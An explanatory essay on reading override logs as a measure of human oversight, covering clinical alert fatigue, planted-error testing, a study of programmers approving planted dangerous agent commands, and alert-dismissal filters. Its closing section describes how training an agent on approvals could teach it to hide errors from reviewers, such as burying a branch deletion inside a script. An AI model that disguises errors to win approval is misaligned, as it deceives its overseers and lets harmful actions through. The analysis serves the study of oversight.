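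Getting a good baseline is also difficult in practice. Doctors who have been dismissing alerts for ten years may already be tired of them when measurement begins, so their responses could stay poor without declining. A hospital can get a better baseline by starting to measure when it installs new software or introduces a new alert.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Jessica Ancker's team tested two explanations of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which doctors receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have seen it. A hospital would reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

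The team used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. These are the estimated effects on how often they accepted a reminder:

| Change | Effect on acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
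| Repeats up by five percentage points as a share of reminders | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
| 100 more visits per year | No significant effect | 0% to 2% higher |

The effects are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more reminder per visit and just under 10% with two more. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

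Almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats too, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so there was little room for acceptance to fall. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of the repeats of drug alerts they had already overridden, and 58.4% of the repeats of those they had accepted the first time. A hospital could therefore remove many interruptions by not repeating an alert that the same clinician has already overridden for the same patient, provided nothing relevant about the patient has changed.

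Ancker and colleagues found no workload effect, but they counted patients and visits over a whole year and had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A doctor who had a quiet year but was rushed one afternoon a week would be counted as having a low workload, so the result doesn't show that rushing is harmless.

Part of the apparent effect of extra reminders may also be reverse causation. A clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders could produce more reminders and more repeats. The study was observational and can't rule this out.

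The study found little sign of desensitisation, but only six new reminders had enough data, which is too few to settle the question. Only one of them, about flu vaccines for older patients, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, the researchers cite another study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

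### Override rates that rise over the years

In a study summarised by Légat and colleagues, Topaz and colleagues found that override rates for drug-allergy alerts at two large American medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Another study in the same review found a rise from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, but it covered only 105 alerts in the first year and 420 in the last.

Doctors wearing out could explain this rise, but so could worse alerts. Suppose that in 2004 doctors dismissed 95% of irrelevant allergy alerts and 30% of valid ones. An override rate of 83.3% then means that 82% of the alerts were irrelevant. The rate would reach 87.6% if the irrelevant share grew to 89% and doctors behaved as before, or if the alerts stayed the same and doctors began dismissing 54% of the valid ones.

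There is some evidence that the alerts were poor. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 alerts about opioids at two Boston hospitals and found an override rate that reached 89.7% in 2013. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2% were non-immune problems such as an upset stomach. At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, only 9.7% of allergy alerts in 2023 had a definite match between the prescribed drug and the substance on the patient's allergy list. Doctors clearly had many poor alerts to dismiss, but these figures don't show that alerts got worse between 2004 and 2013.

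Programmers who review AI-written code show a similar trend, but towards approval. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents over seven months. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews presumably contained only comments. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

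Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. The researchers would expect people whose trust had grown for good reasons to keep inspecting the code just as closely.

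The comments are weaker evidence than they look, because better code gives even a careful reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, and found that experience mattered much more, which counts against the updates as an explanation. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate for someone with 17 reviews, the median in the study. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

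Code review is also a different task from approving an agent's commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A programmer could carefully inspect every line of code and still approve a command that deletes shared branches.

### Response time

The reviewers in Yu's study approved more and commented less, but the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The pull requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how long anyone looked at the code. A measure of attention has to count time from when the output appears on the reviewer's screen.

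Time on screen is easy to measure for pop-up alerts. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 alerts at an American children's hospital, where the median time on screen was eight seconds. Doctors spent seven seconds on alerts that appeared often and 11 seconds on those that appeared only once.

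Baysari and colleagues then tested whether seeing more alerts makes people faster. They had 127 university students prescribe drugs for fictional patients, and varied how many of the first 60 orders triggered an alert. Everyone then wrote another 20 orders with the same ten alerts:

| Orders with an alert in the first phase | Median time per alert in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
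|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts spent about a third less time on each one, but they were no less accurate, and individual response times didn't predict whether a response was correct. They may simply have learned where on the screen to look. The experiment is limited because the students had little clinical knowledge and the researchers had told them to work as quickly as possible. It still shows that a falling response time isn't enough to establish that reviewers are getting worse.

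The type of response mattered much more. Students were about 4.5 times as likely to respond correctly when the right response was to override the alert as when it was to cancel the order. A log of response times would not have revealed this difference. Baysari and colleagues suggest that students learned to favour overriding because it let them finish the task and nobody told them when they were wrong.

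*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes that much research infers fatigue from overrides and response times, on the assumption that tired clinicians dismiss alerts without considering them. Very short response times support that inference when the text is new to the reader, because nobody can read an unfamiliar paragraph in half a second. But a long response time doesn't show that the reviewer was paying attention, since a programmer who takes four minutes to approve a command may have spent them studying it or doing something else.

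Analysts can learn more from response times by comparing how long the same person takes to review different outputs. An attentive programmer should usually spend longer on a command that deletes files than on one that lists them. If both take about a second, the programmer probably isn't distinguishing between them.

### Planted errors at airports

The log gives only indirect evidence of reviewers' attention because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. To measure attention directly, an organisation can plant errors by inserting outputs it knows are wrong into the normal stream of work. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch directly estimates the correct override rate, h, for errors of that kind.

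Airports routinely do this with security officers, who check X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs but almost never find any. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag, records whether the officer spots it, and gives them feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

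Hit rates are high, at about 80% to 90% in earlier studies and 88% at the European airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues worked. But officers may be catching some images because they look fake. When 51 officers rated 600 of these images, they judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

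Even if officers caught every one of the unrealistic images, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall ((88 − 34)/66). Unrealistic images could therefore have inflated the hit rate somewhat, but they can't account for most of it.

The planted images also change the performance they measure. They make threats less rare, which should reduce misses, and they give officers feedback that real bags seldom provide. This benefits airport security, but it means the hit rate doesn't show how well officers would do without the programme.

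### Planting errors in other review work

The method transfers fairly easily to coding agents. The software can show a programmer a harmful command and keep it from running, whatever the programmer clicks. The planted command should look like the agent's usual requests and fit the task, or reviewers will learn to spot the test.

Attention is harder to measure with drug alerts. Planting needless warnings would measure only h, but the danger comes from f, the share of valid warnings that doctors dismiss. To measure f directly, a hospital would have to plant a dangerous prescription with a valid warning, which it can't do in a real patient's record. It can use fictional patients in a training system, as Baysari and colleagues did, though doctors may be more careful when they know it's a simulation.

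Reviewers can miss a planted error even when they are paying attention, if the approval prompt tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful programmer who sees only that line can't tell whether it is safe. Organisations should therefore plant some errors that anyone who reads the screen would catch, and some that need more thought or information. If reviewers catch the obvious errors and miss the rest, the prompt needs improving more than the reviewers' attention does.

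Estimating one reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A team can get a usable estimate much sooner by pooling its results. Analysts should label planted errors in the log and exclude them from the ordinary override rate, because otherwise the agent would look worse in months with more tests.

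Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Secret tests could badly damage trust if someone discovered them, and a reviewer who thinks every strange command is a test may stop reporting commands that are real. Announcing the tests will probably make reviewers more careful, in which case the results show how attentive they are when they expect to be tested. That is fine if the tests continue permanently, as they do at airports.

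### A dangerous command for 1,053 programmers

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind for a coding agent in August 2026, when it announced that a classifier would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default. Users approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

By Ray's reasoning about types of alert, this gap is evidence against general indifference and suggests that users pay less attention to permission prompts in particular. But the comparison isn't entirely fair. A plan is a proposal in ordinary language that the user may want to improve, so many rejections probably change the direction of the work rather than catch errors. A permission prompt may concern a harmless command that there is no reason to refuse.

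To find out whether people would refuse a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier. The published figures imply this breakdown:

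| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If a person had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic reports no matching figures for safe commands, so the study measures h but not f. The missing figures also matter for judging the classifier, because one that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

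Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, and it fits what programmers told Salerno and colleagues about becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous commands were timed at random. If they weren't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

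It is hard to know how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects, so some may have approved the command because they reasonably thought there was nothing to damage. That would make programmers look less careful than they are. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. Each tester saw only one such command, so the study can't show whether a few people catch most errors or everyone catches a few. Anthropic, which makes the product, was also using the results to justify a change to it.

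Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that manual approval lets serious errors through in practice.

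### What a 3% rejection rate could mean

If we assume that real users also catch 13.6% of wrong actions, we can put an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong. Correct overrides alone can't exceed all overrides, so e·h can't exceed r, and

e ≤ r/h = 0.03/0.136 ≈ 22%

The limit applies only if users never refuse a command that was fine. Any mistaken overrides use up part of the 3%, and the implied error rate then drops quickly:

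| Right actions that users refuse (f) | Implied share of wrong actions (e) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 2% | 8.6% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0% |

The true share could be far below 22%, and Anthropic's view that most prompts concern safe, routine commands suggests that it is. Agent B, the hypothetical agent with a 20% error rate, is close to the worst case these figures allow.

Even the upper limit is uncertain, because it depends on h. Sampling error in the study would put the limit anywhere from about 19% to 26%. If users caught only 5% of errors, as the testers did late in their sessions, the limit would be 60%. The testers' 13.6% was also measured only on clearly dangerous commands. If users miss more of the subtle errors, their overall h is lower and the limit is higher.

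Auditing the agent's work to find its real error rate would settle the question much better than measuring the rejection rate more precisely. But the planted command changes how we should interpret the log, because if users resemble the testers, they would approve most dangerous commands too.

### Decisions that never reach the log

Many users have stopped answering approval prompts altogether. Claude Code lets them write allow rules, which approve chosen commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written such a rule for Bash, the program the agent uses to run text commands. About 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers this equivalent in practice, because a Python program can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the prompts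 or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

These choices distort the override rate among the prompts that remain. Suppose a programmer refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, or 3%. They then create a rule that automatically approves routine commands they have never refused, which made up 500 of those requests. If the next 1,000 requests are similar, only 500 reach the programmer, who still refuses 30. The override rate doubles to 6%, although neither the programmer's attention nor the agent has changed. A broad rule can instead lower the rate by approving commands that the programmer would have refused.

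Such rules make trends hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article on the classifier reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, compared with 97% in August. Refusals may have more than halved because users became less attentive, because the agent improved, or because both the users and the prompts they saw had changed. Nobody will be able to tell these explanations apart unless the log records when someone creates a standing permission and which actions it later allows.

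People who turn off approval prompts may still be overseeing the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

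That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that anyone became more watchful. Users who approve every command can object at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. If users interrupted 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in fully automatic ones, an increase in automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would by itself raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be taking on harder tasks, which need more human input.

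Interruptions also happen for different reasons. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, which may well be oversight. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An override log that includes interruptions should therefore record the agent's action at the time and, where possible, the reason for the interruption.

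A company can't use planted permission prompts to test users who have turned prompts off, because those users would never see them. To measure their attention, it would have to let the agent appear to start a harmful action in a safe copy of the project and record whether and how quickly the user stops it.

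## Hiding the warnings that people usually dismiss

A programmer who writes an allow rule chooses which prompts to stop seeing. Researchers have tried to make a similar choice for doctors by training a model on past responses to alerts and hiding the alerts it predicts a doctor will dismiss. Such a model, a dismissal filter, is cheap to build because no expert has to judge any alerts. But without those judgements, it cannot distinguish alerts that doctors were right to dismiss from alerts they should have heeded.

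### How a dismissal filter works

To build a filter, a hospital takes months or years of alerts from its log and attaches the facts available before each alert appeared, such as the patient's age and diagnosis, the drug, the department and the doctor. It labels each alert by the doctor's response, usually as accepted or dismissed. A learning algorithm then finds the combinations of facts that went with acceptance. The resulting model estimates the chance that the doctor will accept each new alert. If that chance is below a threshold, the software hides the alert or shows it only as text that doesn't interrupt the doctor.

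To set the threshold, a hospital can decide what share of alerts to hide, such as the lowest-scoring half, and live with the resulting misses. Or it can decide how many misses it will tolerate and hide as many alerts as that allows. A "miss" here normally means a hidden alert that the doctor would have accepted.

### What three filters counted as a miss

Some of the researchers who reviewed the 23 studies of overrides also built one of the first filters. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) used 6,453 prescriptions from a teaching hospital in Taiwan that had triggered alerts about a drug and the patient's disease. The inputs included the physician's identity, with a separate column for each of 227 doctors. The best model had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that, given one accepted alert and one dismissed alert picked at random, it would score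 the accepted one higher 94% of the time.

The model recognised only 87% of the alerts that doctors accepted, so a hospital using it would hide the other 13%. Judging by the published percentages, doctors would have accepted nearly 18% of the hidden alerts. Doctors accepted about 58% of the alerts in this study, far more than usual, so there were more accepted alerts for the model to miss. The researchers had not yet put the model into use. They proposed recording every alert and sending each doctor a weekly email about them, so doctors could still see the hidden alerts, though possibly days after the patient took the drug.

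A filter published in 2022 did much better by the same measure. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, reports that the filter could hide 54.1% of the medication alerts in a test set while hiding only 0.9% of the alerts that people accepted, or 430 alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten studies, reports that the filter hid alerts with an estimated chance of acceptance below 6%.

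The published figures imply that the test set held about 545,000 alerts and that doctors had dismissed roughly 91% of them. The filter hid about 294,000 of those dismissed alerts, and none of them counts as a miss. If 5% of them were valid, the filter hid about 14,700 valid warnings, 34 times the reported number of misses. The true share could be lower or higher, but the reported miss rate would still be 0.9%.

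The third filter, described in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020), went into live use on reminders that a patient was due a shingles vaccine. These reminders led to an order only about 5% of the time. A reminder was labelled positive if the clinician ordered the vaccine or responded to the reminder in any way, including by postponing or overriding it, and negative if the clinician ignored it and ordered nothing. The filter was meant to hide the lowest-scoring half of the reminders. In a simulation on past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders it would have hidden.

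The hospital then switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. With the filter on, the average number of reminders fell from 6,124 to 3,541 a week (42.2%), while vaccine orders went from 331 to 326, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting orders is a better check than counting acceptances, because a clinician can order the vaccine without a reminder. But the test had only three weeks of each condition, and weekly orders varied enough that the true fall in orders could have been more than 10%.

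| Filter | Alerts hidden | What counted as a miss | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and disease alerts, Taiwan | About 43% (implied, test data) | A hidden alert that the doctor had accepted | 13% of acceptances |
| Medication alerts, 2022 model | 54.1% (test data) | A hidden alert that the doctor had accepted | 0.9% of acceptances |
| Shingles reminders | 42.2% (live use) | A hidden reminder that the clinician had responded to in any way, or that came with a vaccine order | 15 of 6,490 hidden reminders (simulation) |

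None of these definitions counts a valid warning as missed if the doctor would have dismissed it.

### An attentive doctor and an inattentive one

Suppose Dr Patel and Dr Novak each see 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid. Dr Patel accepts 90 of the valid alerts and Dr Novak accepts ten. Neither accepts an invalid one. A hospital trains a filter to hide any alert with less than a 5% chance of acceptance. The filter uses the doctor's identity but has no information that separates valid alerts from invalid ones.

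| | Dr Patel | Dr Novak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Valid alerts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Alerts accepted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of acceptance | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Alerts hidden | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted alerts hidden | 0 | 10 | 10 (10% of acceptances) |
| Valid alerts hidden | 0 | 100 | 100 (50% of valid alerts) |

The filter hides every alert from Dr Novak and none from Dr Patel. It hides 10% of the alerts the doctors accepted but 50% of the valid ones. The figures differ because the labels record what the doctors did, and Dr Novak usually dismissed valid alerts.

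The immediate harm is smaller than one might expect from the 50%. Dr Novak was already dismissing 90 of the 100 valid alerts, so patients lose the benefit of only the other ten. Dr Novak is also spared 990 interruptions that changed nothing.

Worse, the filter makes Dr Novak's lapse permanent and removes it from the log of responses. Before the hospital installed the filter, an audit could have found the 90 valid warnings that Dr Novak dismissed. The hospital could then have offered training, reworded the warnings or asked a pharmacist to check the prescriptions. With the filter on, the override rate falls from 95% to 91%, and the share of displayed valid warnings that doctors dismiss falls from 50% to 10%, even though doctors now heed 90 valid warnings instead of 100.

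A filter with good clinical information would do much better. If its inputs perfectly separated valid alerts from invalid ones but left out the doctor's identity, it would estimate a 50% chance of acceptance for valid alerts and 0% for invalid ones. It would hide all 1,800 invalid alerts and keep all 200 valid ones, including Dr Novak's, because Dr Patel's acceptances would raise the estimate for both doctors. If the hospital added the doctor's identity to the inputs, the estimate for Dr Novak's valid alerts would be 10%, and they would still appear. But if Dr Novak had accepted only four of them, this filter would hide all of Dr Novak's valid alerts.

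Real filters fall in between. In the 2022 model, details of the medication order, such as the dose, contributed most to the predictions. The shingles filter relied most on clinicians' past responses, and individual clinicians had responded to between 0% and 92% of their reminders. So a patient due the vaccine was less likely to prompt a reminder if their clinician usually ignored such reminders.

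There are also good reasons to consider which doctor is seeing the alert. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 physicians and six pharmacists the 24 drug-interaction alerts that doctors at a hospital overrode most often, and asked which ones it could safely turn off for everyone. The alert chosen most often got only 13 of 24 votes. Knowledge of the drugs and monitoring routines varied across the hospital. A cardiologist who knows an interaction well and always orders the right blood test doesn't need the alert, but a surgeon might. A personalised filter can hide it from the cardiologist alone. However, the cardiologist and Dr Novak leave the same record of dismissals, so the hospital would have to check whether the blood tests happen before treating the two doctors differently.

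### Retraining a filter on a log it has shaped

Drugs, staff and software change, so a hospital will want to retrain its filter from time to time. Chen's team retrained the shingles filter every day, adding the previous day's log. But a filter affects the log once it is in use, and as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to the reminders it hid. The hospital has to decide how to treat those hidden alerts in the new training data.

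If the hospital counts hidden alerts as dismissed, the filter's predictions are recorded as if they were the doctor's decisions. Dr Novak had accepted ten alerts out of 1,000. After another 1,000 hidden alerts, the record would show ten out of 2,000, and the estimated chance of acceptance would drop from 1% to 0.5% although Dr Novak hadn't responded to any of the new alerts. If the hospital leaves the hidden alerts out, the estimate stays at 1%. Neither estimate would reflect that Dr Novak had taken a course on drug interactions and would now heed most valid warnings.

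Leaving out hidden alerts also makes errors accumulate in one direction. Suppose a newly hired doctor would accept 10% of alerts. There is a 12% chance that this doctor accepts none of the first 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If the filter then hides every alert, the doctor's later responses can't correct its low estimate of the acceptance rate. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the doctor keeps seeing alerts and dismissing them. Showing a random share of the alerts that would otherwise be hidden would reveal both kinds of error.

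Most of the research on such feedback loops comes from simulations of models that predict illness or death. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death and the doctor believes it, the patient may get palliative care instead of treatment, and die. The next version of the model then trains on that death as if the prediction had been right.

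The researchers simulated this with 31,269 records from a Boston hospital, changing "survived" to "died" whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it. They initially set the model's threshold so that it would raise a false alarm for 20% of survivors. The false alarm rate kept rising as they retrained the model on the altered records, even though they reset the threshold to aim for 20% after every update. The AUROC stayed stable because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, which hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

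In one comparison by Adam and colleagues, a model trained on the earliest two years of data and never updated did better than one updated every year with the feedback loop present. Without the loop, the updated model was much better. The loop was also considerably weaker when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The researchers describe their work as a worst-case analysis, and real doctors would presumably notice a model that kept predicting deaths too often. They would have less chance to notice a dismissal filter's mistakes, because they wouldn't see the alerts it hid.

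They also tested ways to limit the damage. Retraining on only the most recent year was among the worst, because it dropped older records that the model hadn't affected and that held back the drift. The best was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted a death. For a dismissal filter, this would mean discarding the hidden alerts. The filter could then no longer confirm its own predictions, but Dr Novak's estimate would stay stuck. They also suggest checking whether the model suddenly appears to predict more of the deaths correctly after it goes into use. A filter that counts hidden alerts as dismissals would show a similar false improvement.

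Correct predictions can also distort the data. If a model correctly warns that a patient is in danger, doctors may step in and save the patient. The next model then trains on a record in which someone with those warning signs survived. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes such models as potential "victims of their own success".

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of effect in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. Their data covered 130,000 critical care admissions, according to the medical news site I.M. Matters (2023). After one round of retraining, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it classed correctly. A death-prediction model that they built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15%. When both models were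 in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital therefore can't avoid the problem just by never retraining its filter, because its other models may be changing patients' care and records.

There is much less direct evidence about how dismissal filters behave over time. Only two of the ten systems that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed had reached hospital practice, and both looked for prescribing errors instead of predicting doctors' responses. None of the ten studies tested its model at an outside hospital. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining.

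### Does hiding alerts restore attention?

The best argument for filtering is that doctors who see fewer useless alerts may pay more attention to the rest. Suppose doctors heed 50 of 100 valid alerts, and a filter hides most of the useless alerts along with ten valid ones. Patients are better off if doctors then heed more than 50 of the remaining 90. Ancker's findings on reminders suggest this is possible.

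A hospital in Baltimore tested the idea by turning off all drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. For orders with only one alert, where they could tell which alert the doctor was responding to, the results were:

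| Alert type | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that doctors became more attentive. The figures would look the same if doctors had always accepted about 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones. The duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test because the hospital hadn't changed the rules for them. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The comparison isn't exact, since some orders that used to trigger several alerts now triggered only one. Still, these results show no sign that attention recovered, and Knight and colleagues describe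 earlier studies as inconsistent. Perhaps the doctors still saw too many useless alerts, or habits formed over ten years take longer than five months to change.

Graafsma and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a trial in intensive care. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12% when hospitals showed only the drug interaction alerts that were clinically relevant in that setting. This is better evidence than a rising acceptance rate because it concerns the drugs patients received. But it supports hiding alerts that someone has assessed as irrelevant, and doesn't show that a model can identify those alerts from dismissals alone.

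Hospitals can also avoid using dismissals as labels. In their allergy study, Masud and colleagues warn that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions, and instead look for evidence in the patient's record that the drug is safe. Another system, MedGuard, issues few alerts. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it issued them for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some of those acceptances only added a missing diagnosis to the record, so the rate doesn't measure how often MedGuard made a prescription safer.

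### Using predicted dismissals to improve the rules

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Liu's team used predicted dismissals to suggest alert changes to human experts. They trained a model on almost three million alerts from 2019 and 2020, then extracted readable rules for when users were unlikely to accept one. One rule was that users rarely accept breast-cancer screening alerts for hospice patients. The corresponding suggestion is to stop showing that alert for any hospice patient, whichever doctor is treating them.

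The team kept 1,727 suggestions, all for situations where users had accepted fewer than 2% of the alerts. They compared these with changes the hospital had made to its alerts and interviewed clinicians about other suggestions. They classed 96 as helpful, including one to stop showing pregnancy warnings about anti-inflammatory drugs on the ward for women who had already given birth. Together, the 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

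The interviews also revealed alerts that doctors were wrong to ignore. One suggestion was to stop showing an urgent suicide-risk alert to staff logged in to a behavioural health consultation department, because they rarely accepted it. The clinicians rejected this because the department someone logs in to doesn't affect whether the patient is in danger. They thought the staff might need more training. A dismissal filter using the same prediction could have hidden the alert.

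This method removes far fewer alerts than the 54.1% that Liu's earlier filter could hide, although the two figures come from different sets of alerts. Vanderbilt also already had an active programme for reviewing its alerts, so a hospital without one might gain more. About 92% of the reduction came from two alerts, one reminding staff to mark a patient as being in bed and the other about incomplete medication lists at admission. Changing those two rules would have achieved most of the benefit with very little expert time.

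Experts still have to read the suggestions, and a prediction that users will dismiss an alert doesn't explain why. The comments that doctors leave when they override alerts might help. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to summarise these comments. A comment such as "patient has already given birth" points to a rule that needs changing.

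## Training an AI system to be approved

A dismissal filter hides some outputs without changing the rest. A company can also use its override log to retrain the system itself, so that people override it less. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates different responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If approvals get a positive reward and overrides a negative one, the model learns to produce whatever reviewers approve, which isn't always correct work.

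### Four ways to lower the override rate

In the equation r = e·h + (1 − e)·f, the error rate e belongs to the system. The correct override rate h and the mistaken override rate f describe the reviewer, but they also depend on the outputs, because some errors are easier to spot than others and some correct actions look more alarming than others. Training can therefore change all three. If programmers start overriding a coding agent less often, the agent may have learned to do any of the following:

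- **Make fewer errors (e falls).** The agent stops deleting branches that the user wanted to keep.
- **Make errors that reviewers miss (h falls).** The agent puts the deletion inside a script, and the programmer sees only a routine request to run the script.
- **Avoid correct but unfamiliar outputs (f falls).** The agent stops proposing a command that would do the job best, because programmers who don't recognise it tend to refuse it.
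- **Give reviewers less to review.** The agent asks a question instead of acting, or sticks to commands that an allow rule already covers. The number of overrides falls, and so does the rate if the agent drops the actions that programmers were most likely to refuse.

Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of an agent, and programmers review 10,000 actions from each.

| | Model A | Model B |
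|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 2% | 10% |
| Correct override rate, h | 50% | 10% |
| Mistaken override rate, f | 3% | 0.5% |
| Wrong actions | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong actions overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Right actions overridden | 294 | 45 |
| Override rate, r | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 900 |

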